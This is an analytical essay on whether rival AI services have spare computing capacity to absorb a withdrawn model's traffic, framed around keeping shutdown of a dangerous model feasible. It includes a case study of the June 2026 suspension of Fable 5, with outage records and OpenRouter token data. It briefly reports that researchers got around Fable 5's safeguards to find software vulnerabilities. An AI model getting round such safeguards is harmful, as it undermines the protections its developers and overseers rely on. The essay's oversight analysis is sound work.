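# Whether remaining AI services have the computing capacity to take over the traffic of a withdrawn model

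## What happens to demand and to hardware when a model is withdrawn

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and people and programs use them over the internet. When a company withdraws a widely used model, whether on a government's order or because the company has failed, much of that model's work moves to other models, which need chips to do it. The remaining services' spare capacity matters for AI safety because switching off a model that proves dangerous is the simplest remedy, and people will hesitate to do it if nothing can take the model's place.

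People usually object to switching off a model because too much depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, notes that the case for an off switch assumes operators can interrupt a system without creating a greater hazard, and that this assumption weakens once essential services rely on the system. The essay *Un-unpluggability* likens such systems to organisations that are too big to fail, because removing one harms people who value what it supports and so gives them a reason to resist. It proposes avoiding the dependence or building capacity in advance to relieve the harm. Spare chips at other providers are one form of such capacity, and if there are enough of them, the objection is much weaker.

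Some of the difficulty would remain even if rivals had free capacity. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* stresses that companies are reluctant to turn off models that bring in revenue. Free capacity at a rival may increase that reluctance, since customers who move may not come back. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice rather than a red button, and its design includes redundancy and fallbacks that need no AI.

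### From chips to answers

Inference means running a model to answer requests after it has been trained. The model handles text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It processes the prompt in blocks, then generates the answer one token at a time. For each request in progress, the chip's memory holds a record of all the tokens so far, called the key–value cache, which grows until the answer is complete. A chip's memory, as well as its computing speed, therefore limits how many requests it can serve at once.

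An accelerator is a chip that runs AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), counting one Nvidia H100 GPU as 1 and every other chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to the H100's. The research group Epoch AI estimates companies' computing power in this unit. The conversion is rough for inference. Nvidia rates the H100 at about three times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the A100, but *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses constants for a 70-billion-parameter model in which the H100 completes each step of generating text only about twice as fast.

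Utilisation is the share of a fleet's usable serving capacity that is in use. Headroom is the extra load the fleet can take while still meeting its targets for speed and reliability. Both change by the hour. The peak-to-mean ratio, which is the load at the busiest time divided by the average load, measures how much the load varies. *MOLT* (2026), a paper on sharing chip memory, gives weekly ratios for three logs of real requests: 1.7 for a chat service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, 3.0 for a code service there, and 4.1 for a dataset called BurstGPT. With a ratio of 1.7, a fleet of fixed size that is 50% used on average is 85% used at its busiest and may have no headroom in that hour. Chips that a provider buys to cover the peak are mostly idle. *ROSE* (2026) replayed a day of production traffic on eight GPUs running a small model, and the GPUs' arithmetic units were on average only 18.9% in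 use.

GPU utilisation, the standard measure of GPU use, can also understate spare capacity. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform for AI agents with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. A likely reason is that utilisation mostly measures whether a chip is busy at all, and a chip counts as busy whether it is handling five requests or fifty. At a night-time reading of 61%, far more than 39% of the serving capacity could therefore be free.

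Providers set rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens a customer may send per minute. When demand nears capacity, they can lower these limits or reject requests, and they rarely make everyone wait instead. *Simple is Better* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Bailian service, when close to capacity, commonly sends requests to a less busy cluster or, in non-critical cases, rejects them. A chip shortage can therefore lead to rejected requests or lower limits without causing an outage that a status page would record.

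### Three kinds of withdrawal

In a *model withdrawal*, a provider stops offering one model but keeps the hardware. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced one such case, in which the company disabled its model Fable 5 for all customers and left its older models running. The chips that served the withdrawn model can be reused once they load another model. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of electricity use in AI data centres, gives loading times of 2 minutes for a 72-billion-parameter model on three GPUs and 15 minutes for a 671-billion-parameter model on twenty. The industry as a whole can therefore have about as much serving hardware as before within the hour. But if users dislike the provider's remaining models and go to a rival, the provider may have idle chips while the rival runs out.

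In a *provider exit*, a company stops serving all its models at once, including the ones its customers would have tried next. The chips it rented go back to the cloud companies that own them, which can rent them to someone else. Loading a model still takes minutes, but a new tenant must first sign a contract and set up its own software. It also needs a model to run, either its own if it is a competitor or an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. The capacity therefore comes back after a delay that depends more on contracts and setup work than on the hardware.

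A *hardware shutdown* takes chips out of use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says a government might want this to stop a data centre that is running an AI system that is out of human control, or one that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. While the site is shut down, other services can't use its computing capacity. If the site also houses other customers' models, their traffic is displaced too, even though nobody wanted to stop those models.

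### How many accelerators the displaced demand needs

Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, give the basic rule for sizing a service: divide the rate at which requests arrive by the rate at which one GPU can complete them, and divide again by the utilisation the operator is willing to run at. Two changes adapt this to a withdrawal. Requests become tokens, which are easier to compare across services, and a correction enters for the fact that two models rarely use the same number of tokens on the same task:

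$$N = \frac{D \times r}{q \times u}$$

Here $N$ is the number of accelerators needed, and $D$ is the peak displaced demand in tokens per second. The ratio $r$ is the number of tokens the substitute uses per task divided by the number the withdrawn model used, $q$ is the substitute's throughput in tokens per second per accelerator, and $u$ is the target utilisation.

Suppose the withdrawn model produced an average of a million tokens per second, with a peak-to-mean ratio of 1.7, and that the substitute needs 1.2 times as many tokens per task. The substitute must then produce 2.04 million tokens per second at peak. For the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 at reduced numerical precision, Du and colleagues assume 1,400 tokens per second on ten H100s, or 140 per chip. At a target utilisation of 85%, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 17,100 chips, or about 41,300 if the peak-to-mean ratio were 4.1. The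 much smaller Qwen-2.5 72B, at 600 tokens per second per chip, would need only 4,000 at the lower ratio. These throughputs come from public benchmarks, and a well-tuned installation may achieve much higher throughput. Still, the spread shows that the number of chips needed depends at least as much on which substitute people accept as on how much traffic the withdrawn model had.

The ratio $r$ can understate the burden when memory is the limit. In the model of Nie and colleagues, a GPU's capacity depends on the cache space each request occupies, summed over every step of processing. A longer answer takes up more space and holds it for longer. If the prompt and the withdrawn model's answer are each about 800 tokens, and the substitute's answer is twice as long, total occupancy rises about 2.7-fold.

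Moving users to another provider also creates one-time computing work. On the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median request carried about 70,000 tokens of earlier context and got back 188 tokens of output. The system could handle this because it had already processed most of the context, with 98.1% of the median request's input in the cache. A user who switches to another company has no cache there, so the first request of every displaced session makes the new provider process the entire context, where the old one had to process perhaps a fiftieth of it. For agent work, the computing load could therefore be higher in the first hours after a withdrawal than it is later, and a count of output tokens would not include this extra work.

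### The share rule

The sizing formula needs figures that companies seldom publish. A cruder rule needs only market shares and utilisation. Let total traffic be $L$ and suppose that every provider has sized its fleet in proportion to its load, so that all run at the same utilisation $U$ at the busiest hour. Total capacity is then $L/U$. A provider with share $s$ of the traffic disappears together with its chips. The survivors keep capacity $(1-s)L/U$ and now face the whole load $L$, so their utilisation rises to $U/(1-s)$. They cope only if this stays at or below the safe maximum, $u_{\max}$, which means

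$$U \le (1-s)\,u_{\max}$$

If the substitutes use $r$ times as many tokens per task, the survivors' load becomes $(1-s)+sr$ times the old total, and the condition tightens to $U \le u_{\max}(1-s)/(1-s+sr)$. With a safe maximum of 85%, the figure that Chen and colleagues use, the two conditions give these limits:

| Share of traffic lost | Extra load on survivors | Highest earlier utilisation, $r = 1$ | Highest earlier utilisation, $r = 1.5$ |
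|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 76.5% | 72.9% |
| 25% | 33% | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 67% | 51.0% | 42.5% |

If the withdrawn model served a tenth of the market, the remaining services could absorb its traffic with the spare capacity a cautious operator might keep anyway. They could absorb two fifths of the market only if they had been using about half of their capacity at the busiest hour, and keeping that much spare on purpose is expensive.

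Both of the rule's assumptions are doubtful. The first is that displaced users spread evenly across the remaining services, when they tend to pick one or two obvious alternatives. If a model with 10% of all traffic disappears and everyone goes to a single service that had 20%, that service's load rises by half, and it can cope only if its utilisation was 57% or lower beforehand. The second assumption is that the chips disappear along with the provider. This is reasonable for a hardware shutdown and for the first days of a provider exit. In a model withdrawal, it applies to the rivals only if all the users leave the provider. To the extent that users stay and accept the provider's other models, load and chips remain together, and utilisation changes only because of differences in token use and throughput.

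Different models' traffic does not always peak at the same time, so a substitute needs enough capacity for the peak of the combined traffic, which can be well below the sum of the separate peaks. *C2CServe* (2026) examined three weeks of traffic to 89 models at Alibaba and found that one model's burst often fell in another's idle period, making the total traffic smoother than that of the individual models. It is less clear how much this helps with two large general-purpose services, because their users mostly keep the same working hours.

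### Why a fleet cannot run full

A safe maximum below 100% looks like waste. The reason for it is that requests arrive irregularly, and the simplest model of a queue shows how much this matters. One machine serves requests one at a time. Arrivals are random, and service times vary randomly around an average $T$. At utilisation $u$ the average time a request spends in the system, waiting and being served, is

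$$\frac{T}{1-u}$$

With an average service time of 2 seconds, a request takes an average of 4 seconds at 50% utilisation, 10 seconds at 80% and 40 seconds at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the time, because a queue that builds up by chance can shrink only when the machine has spare capacity, which falls from 20% to 5%. By the share rule, losing a provider with 16% of the traffic is enough to push the remaining providers from 80% to 95%. Above 100%, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts, so there is no stable average time.

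Real model serving differs from this picture in several ways, some helpful and some not. A GPU processes requests in batches, and each step produces one token for every request in the batch. Chen and colleagues describe the duration of a step as a fixed time plus a small amount per request. For a 70-billion-parameter model on an A100, the fixed time is 8 milliseconds and each request adds 0.65 milliseconds. With 64 requests, a step takes about 50 milliseconds and the GPU produces about 1,290 tokens per second. With 128, the most that its memory holds at a context of 8,000 tokens, a step takes 91 milliseconds and output rises to about 1,400 tokens per second. Doubling the batch therefore adds 9% to output but nearly halves the speed at which each answer appears. So a batched service slows down well before anyone has to queue. An operator can trade speed for volume during a surge, but the gain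 in volume is small near the maximum batch size.

Large fleets also have an advantage over the single machine. A request has to wait only if every server is occupied, which is rare in a big pool until utilisation gets high. For a pool of $c$ servers, Chen and colleagues estimate the wait that 99% of requests stay below as

$$W_{99} \approx \frac{P_{\text{wait}}\,T}{c\,(1-u)} \times \frac{1+V}{2} \times \ln 100$$

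where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that all servers are busy and $V$ measures how much service times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The dangerous factor $1/(1-u)$ is still there, but $P_{\text{wait}}/c$ keeps it small until close to the limit, after which the wait rises steeply. Nie and colleagues saw this shape on real hardware. Eight A100s serving an 8-billion-parameter model could complete 26.7 requests per second, against 25.8 in theory. At 24 arrivals per second, 90% of capacity, no more than 13 requests were ever waiting. At 40 per second the queue grew in a straight line.

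*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that once the expected workload exceeds the cache memory, no scheduling method can stop waiting times from growing without limit. The operator then has to add chips or serve less traffic.

### How much margin a service needs

Chen and colleagues built their simulator to find the smallest fleet that meets a latency target. It caps utilisation at 85% and can also add spare machines to cover hardware under repair, for which they cite a rule of about 5%. An operator who follows both rules uses at most about 81% of its installed GPU capacity.

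Even this is too generous for one kind of work. In a simulation, a fleet of 24 H100s served coding agents whose requests took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The fleet ran at about 30% utilisation but still missed its target, because the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 1,052 milliseconds for their first token, against a limit of 1,000. Long requests held memory for minutes and blocked short ones. Adding one GPU and splitting the fleet into separate pools for short and long requests cut the figures to 17 and 147 milliseconds. This is poor evidence that agent services in general fail at 30% utilisation, because the traffic was synthetic, the miss was narrow, and in another run of the same study 25 GPUs with randomly distributed requests met the target easily, at 292 milliseconds. But it does show that low utilisation does not prove headroom, and that an influx of long agent tasks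 can hurt a service more than its token count suggests.

The simulation also showed economies of scale. When traffic rose 16-fold, from 25 to 400 requests per second, the number of GPUs needed rose only 5.75-fold, from 4 to 23. Most of that gain came at low traffic. Between 200 and 400 requests per second, the fleet grew almost in proportion to traffic, from 12 GPUs to 23. The share rule's proportional sizing is therefore probably close enough for companies with tens of thousands of accelerators.

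Du and colleagues tested on physical chips how much spare capacity a service needs. They ran two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on its own A100, and found that together they could deliver at most 475 tokens per second while keeping the wait to 2.5 seconds for the first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one. They then took three 15-minute stretches of real traffic from BurstGPT, kept the fluctuations, and scaled the average load to 85%, 90% and 95% of that capacity. All three stretches met the limits at 85% and 90%, but one failed at 95%. Three short stretches on two chips are weak evidence for an exact threshold, but the result fits the 90% point in the experiment by Nie and colleagues. With no latency requirement, a single A100 running the same model in back-to-back batches produced about 1,420 tokens per second. A strained service can therefore handle considerably more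 traffic if users accept slow answers or the work can wait to be processed in bulk.

A larger simulation in the same study covered three data-centre campuses with 40,960 GPUs in all, whose operators schedule models ahead using a demand forecast. When the typical forecast error was 10%, a plan that held back a tenth of capacity served 99.34% of tokens, compared with 96.61% for a plan without a reserve. The reserve raised the cost per token by 3.33%. This is an inexpensive way to cover ordinary errors in forecasting a provider's own traffic, but a sudden 67% increase is much larger than those errors.

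Some operators keep more spare capacity than this. According to *MOLT*, one serving platform aims by default for 60% GPU utilisation and adds or removes chips to stay there. If that figure is taken at face value, a market of such fleets could lose 29% of its traffic-weighted capacity before the remaining fleets passed 85% utilisation. Adding chips beyond that takes minutes, if any are free. However, an operator that optimises hard for price removes the spare capacity that a rival's customers would need. In *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds*, Cheng and Nguyen (2026) compared fleet plans in simulation and found that the plan with the lowest projected cost left demand unserved when conditions were worse than forecast, while plans with some slack absorbed the change.

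Spare capacity also depends on the time of day. A fixed fleet sized to reach 85% utilization at its own peak has no room for extra traffic at that hour. With a peak-to-mean ratio of 1.7, the same fleet runs at 50% in an average hour, and by the share rule it and its peers can then absorb the traffic of a withdrawn model with 41% of the market. After a withdrawal, service could therefore be normal at night and on weekends but slow on weekday afternoons, with some requests refused. Automated triggers started 35.8% of all tasks on the platform that Zheng and colleagues measured, and some of these tasks could presumably run at night instead.

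## Fable 5, June 2026: a leading model withdrawn for eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented it as more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available. That Friday the US government ordered Anthropic to end access to the model for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic ended it for all users. The order remained in force for eighteen days, and Anthropic kept its chips throughout.

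### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to all customers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities.

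Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm Eastern Time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, cites a person close to the company as saying it had 90 minutes to comply.

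The shutdown took longer than that. IsDown (2026), a site that copies companies' outage notices, lists Anthropic's notice of the suspension at 8:50pm. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves a 9:26pm notice in which Amazon's cloud service, which resells Anthropic's models, told customers it was revoking access in all regions at Anthropic's request. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records the last reply just before 9:58pm and the first error at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later.

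The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not mention US citizens. It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of excluding foreign nationals only by excluding everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

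On 26 June, as a first step in restoring access, the government let Anthropic bring Mythos 5 back for a list of organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic could tell these customers apart from the rest, which it could not do with individuals who had signed up on a website. An order aimed at some of a model's users can therefore displace all of its traffic. Capacity estimates for such an order should start from the model's whole load, unless the provider already sorts its users by the criterion the order uses.

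### A substitute that was already running

Before the withdrawal order, Anthropic already had software that passed some Fable 5 requests to its next-most-capable model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. When the order came, Opus 4.8 was therefore already handling a small part of Fable 5's traffic in addition to its own.

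From 9:59pm, Willison's script received an error message with instructions for developers to use Opus 4.8 instead. Amazon also notified customers that Opus 4.8 was unaffected. Switching could be as simple as changing the model's name in a line of code, with the same account, contract and price list. It would be harder for most users if their provider failed.

Throughput per chip and tokens per task, the two quantities in the sizing formula that differ between models, determine whether the move needed more chips. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8 according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. If the prices are roughly proportional to the chip time each model needs, a chip switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 produces about twice as many tokens. The freed chips can then carry the displaced work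 as long as Opus 4.8 uses no more than twice as many tokens per task.

Opus 4.8 probably used somewhat more tokens than Fable 5 for the same work. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its earlier models, and one early customer found that it finished spreadsheet tasks 25–30% faster than Opus 4.8 and in fewer turns. Another customer, testing it on physics research, reported that it used a third as many reasoning tokens as another model, which the customer did not name. If Opus 4.8 had needed three times as many tokens for all traffic, the freed chips could not have covered the load, but physics research is unlikely to have been much of that traffic. Prices also include profit and reflect what customers will pay, so the twofold price difference is only a rough guide to the difference in computing load. On balance, the withdrawal probably reduced the load on Anthropic's fleet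 or left it about the same.

That conclusion assumes that the company gave the chips to Opus 4.8. The company's statements do not describe how it used the chips, and it could have used some for training or research.

### Errors on Opus 4.8 before and after

Anthropic posts a notice when a model's error rate rises. If displaced users were straining Opus 4.8, one would expect more of these notices after 12 June.

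IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) shows that Anthropic began investigating the first incident at 02:03 UTC on 13 June (10:03pm on 12 June in the eastern US), four minutes after Willison lost access, and had resolved it by 02:11. Displaced traffic is a plausible cause, since Opus 4.8 had no cache for the conversations and coding sessions that moved to it. But Anthropic's engineers were also reconfiguring a large service at the time, and a mistake in that work could have caused the same errors.

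The rest of the weekend passed without an incident. On Monday 15 June Opus 4.8 had raised error rates for 2.6 hours, according to a second IsDown page of that title, and then came the worst stretch of the month. From Tuesday evening to Wednesday afternoon, UTC, Anthropic opened seven incidents in about 23 hours:

- On Tuesday at 17:23 all Sonnet and Opus models began to fail on around 10% of requests. From 18:00 until 19:20 Opus 4.8 alone averaged the same rate, as Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reported.
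- IsDown lists two more incidents on Opus 4.8 that evening, at 19:59 and 20:50.
- Just after midnight Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both had trouble for two hours and three minutes, a duration recorded in Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8* (2026).
- On Wednesday Opus 4.8 failed again from 04:59 to 05:41, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). A second notice under that heading ran from 08:24 to 10:03 and a third from 15:34 to 16:28.

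IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that paying users received a "529 Overloaded" error during the 08:24 incident. The error's label is the most direct evidence in the record of a capacity shortage.

More incidents followed on 19 June, 22 June (three, at 00:37, 08:11 and 19:14) and early on 23 June. A major outage later on 23 June lasted about 85 minutes and, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026), affected users of the website, the apps and the programming interface. Pulsetic's *elevated errors on Opus 48* (2026) lists a brief incident on 27 June, the last before Fable 5 returned.

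In the 18 days after the cut-off, at least 16 incidents involved Opus 4.8 or several models at once. There were nine in the 15 days before it, counting from the first incident listed for Opus 4.8 on 29 May. The rate rose from 0.6 to about 0.9 a day, but there are good reasons not to attribute the increase to Fable 5's displaced users.

The service was already unreliable. IsDown lists 43 incidents of all kinds in the 25 days from 18 May to 11 June, and only five of those days had none. IsDown's *Opus 4.8 degraded service* (2026) records the same "529 Overloaded" errors on 6 June, three days before Fable 5 was released. Counts this small also vary a lot. Seven of the 16 later incidents fall within that one bad day and may well have had a common cause.

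The timing of the incidents also doesn't suggest a simple excess of demand. Six of the 16 began between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC, when it is night in the United States. About a third of the 43 earlier incidents began in the same hours, so whatever caused the overnight incidents had been causing them for weeks. Several of the incidents affected Sonnet or Haiku models as well as Opus 4.8. A fault in a shared component would cause this, but so could a shortage in a shared pool of chips.

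Anthropic did not say what caused any of this. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) noted on 23 June that the company had published no root-cause analysis of that day's outage. Displaced users may have caused some strain, especially in the first minutes, but the record doesn't establish that they did. It does rule out a collapse, because nine requests in ten still succeeded in the worst episode for which Anthropic gave an error rate.

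The Financial Times, Bloomberg Government, Fortune and The Next Web did not mention an overload at any of Anthropic's rivals in their coverage of the suspension. Journalists might have missed a mild slowdown, but they would probably have noticed if OpenAI or Google had begun turning customers away.

### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on the suspension, used these figures to group 446 models by vendor and compare four weeks in June. It concluded that Anthropic had lost share mainly to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 during the suspension.

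The figures for total traffic and shares in the table come from the article, which reports Anthropic's volume for only the second and fourth weeks. The other two volumes are share times total, and the last row is recalculated from the article's daily GLM figures.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens, trillions | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
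| Anthropic's tokens, trillions | 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.7 | 5.63 |
| MiniMax's share | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| GLM's share as published | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| GLM's share from daily figures | 1.8% | 1.3% | about 8% | about 7% |

The published GLM shares cannot be right. GLM-5.1, the older model, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the article's own daily count. That is 0.44 trillion a week, or 1.8% of the total, but the table lists 0%. The table probably includes only GLM-5.2, because that model's daily tokens alone add up to about 4.8% of traffic in the third week and 6.6% in the fourth, very close to the published 4.7% and 6.7%. GLM traffic still grew enormously, but from a small base rather than from zero.

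In the first week, the shares of the eight vendors in the table add up to 99.8%, which leaves almost nothing for other companies on a service with hundreds of models. The totals may therefore include only the most heavily used models, in which case small changes in share don't mean much. The article's dates are also unreliable. It gives GLM-5.2's release as one day after the ban, but its own table lists 16 June, four days after. It also gives Fable 5's return as 3 July instead of 1 July.

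The daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones. If developers who lost Fable 5 had turned to GLM, its traffic should have risen from 13 June. It fell:

| Date | GLM-5.1, billion tokens | GLM-5.2, billion tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 June, daily average | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Saturday 13 June | 41.9 | 0 | 41.9 |
| Sunday 14 June | 35.7 | 0 | 35.7 |
| Monday 15 June | 50.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
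| Tuesday 16 June | 231.5 | 30.2 | 261.7 |
| Wednesday 17 June | 345.5 | 254.8 | 600.3 |
| Thursday 18 June | 224.0 | 296.7 | 520.7 |
| Friday 19 June | 66.8 | 265.0 | 331.9 |
| 22–30 June, daily average | 30 | 300 | 330 |

GLM's traffic was below its early June average even on the first working day without Fable 5. It jumped on the day Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2. A new, cheap and well-reviewed model attracts traffic whether or not a competitor has just disappeared, and *Quantitative Analysis* puts GLM-5.2's price at a tenth of Fable 5's. The ban may have made more people willing to try GLM-5.2, but these numbers are not enough to separate that effect from the ordinary effect of a launch.

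The spike in the older model, GLM-5.1, is harder to explain. Its traffic rose to more than five times the usual level on 17 June and was back to normal two days later. The article leaves open whether developers' tools switched to it automatically or people were trying both versions by hand. If the tools switched because GLM-5.2 was at capacity, the spike reflects a shortage that lasted about two days, which would fit with Z.ai's own lack of computing capacity at the time. Either way, the companies hosting GLM models served nearly ten times the usual OpenRouter traffic on 17 June. OpenRouter's figures exclude traffic from the hosts' direct customers, so their total load may have grown by a much smaller proportion.

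MiniMax's loss of share also weakens the claim that GLM took Anthropic's share. Between the second week and the fourth, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 percentage points and Anthropic lost 3.1, even though nobody had banned MiniMax's models. Some of Anthropic's decline could therefore have come from the same shifts among developers that reduced MiniMax's share.

Anthropic's volume fell by 0.32 trillion tokens a week, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion, while GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion. Even if the ban caused all of Anthropic's decline, the lost tokens could account for only about a sixth of GLM's growth. Anthropic might have grown with the market if Fable 5 had stayed. If it had kept its 20.7% share, it would have had about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, about 1 trillion more than it did. Moving that 1 trillion to the other vendors on OpenRouter would have added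 about 4% to their combined traffic. A fleet with the margins described earlier can take on an extra 4%, and OpenRouter's total traffic grew by more than that in an ordinary week of June.

Anthropic's volume had risen by a little over a fifth since the week before Fable 5's release. The article instead starts its comparison from the launch week, when curiosity about the new model was highest, and four of that week's seven days fell on or before the day of the ban.

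The OpenRouter figures cover a small and unusual part of the market. In June, OpenAI had between 2.9% and 4.5% of OpenRouter's traffic and the phone maker Xiaomi had between 12.3% and 15.1%, which is very different from their positions among AI users in general. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models or save money, and they can switch models more easily than other users. Most people with a Claude subscription and most companies with a contract would have switched less. The figures also count prompt tokens, which take much less computing per token than output, so they can't be converted directly into the number of chips needed.

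### A model three days old

Fable 5 had been on sale for about three and a half days when it was withdrawn. Most of its users had been using something else the week before, very often Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, and they went back to it. The chips that had served them on 8 June were still there on 13 June, along with any that Anthropic had set aside for Fable 5. Apart from a few days of growth in demand, Anthropic was back where it had been the previous Monday.

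Customers hadn't had time to depend on the model either. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester, which judged that direct losses were limited because companies had not integrated Fable 5 deeply in 72 hours. So the case isn't evidence against the objection that too much depends on AI models to switch them off.

Later spending data suggest that Fable 5 would not have been a large share of Anthropic's load even once it was better established. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that in August Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools among the 70,000 businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp. At launch, its tokens cost at least twice as much as those of Anthropic's other models, so 11% of the spending probably means 6% of the tokens or less. Subscribers, whose usage doesn't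 appear as spending per token, may have used Fable 5 more or less heavily, and demand was surely more intense in the first days. Still, if Fable 5 had been withdrawn in an orderly way in August, rivals would have needed capacity for only a few per cent of Anthropic's traffic, even if every Fable 5 user had left the company.

According to Hammond, Anthropic's revenue growth weakened in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable 5, and then recovered; annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. The weaker growth doesn't show that customers left, because a customer who replaced Fable 5 with the same number of Opus 4.8 tokens would have paid half as much.

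The case shows that a provider can withdraw its best model from all its users within an evening, and that an older model on the same infrastructure can take over without a general failure. This depended on Anthropic still running the older model at scale. Companies retire old models to free chips for new ones, so a withdrawal six months after the predecessor's retirement would leave users with a weaker fallback, or with none at the same company. The outcome would also have been different if the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.8 at the same time, as it might if a flaw affected every recent model from one developer.

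### What customers said they missed

The complaints from businesses were about the quality of the models still available to them. On Sunday 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created uncertainty in the market. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told the outlet that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the suspension left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar AI.

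Nobody in that report said they had been unable to get a request answered. Security teams lacked a particular ability, and more chips running Opus 4.8 would not have supplied it. Anthropic disputed that much had been lost in the area that worried the government. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and finding a few known flaws is much easier than the months-long security work Gloster had in mind. But it does mean that users who moved to another model lost nothing on some tasks, while on harder ones spare capacity elsewhere would not have helped.

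Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards workarounds in less transparent channels. No provider's published traffic would include this displaced demand.

### Rationing when the model came back

Capacity mattered more for Fable 5's release and return than for its absence. At launch, Anthropic said it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Flat-fee subscribers were to have the model at no extra cost only until 22 June, then buy usage credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to make it a standard part of their plans. Anthropic had therefore already planned to end subscribers' included access before the last week of the ban, unless capacity allowed an extension.

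The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a usage limit, a form of rationing that no status page records. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they would need credits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that this half was part of the normal allowance, not extra, and that Fable models use up the allowance faster than others. If Fable 5 counted at twice the rate of Opus 4.8, as the prices suggest, a subscriber could get a quarter as much work from it in a week as from using the whole allowance on Opus 4.8.

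A third IsDown page, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), records about 40 minutes of errors on the evening of 1 July, US time. Opus 4.8 had a new source of load by then. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and each flagged request went to Opus 4.8. But incidents of this length had been common since May, so one on the day Fable 5 returned is weak evidence that the return and the errors were connected.

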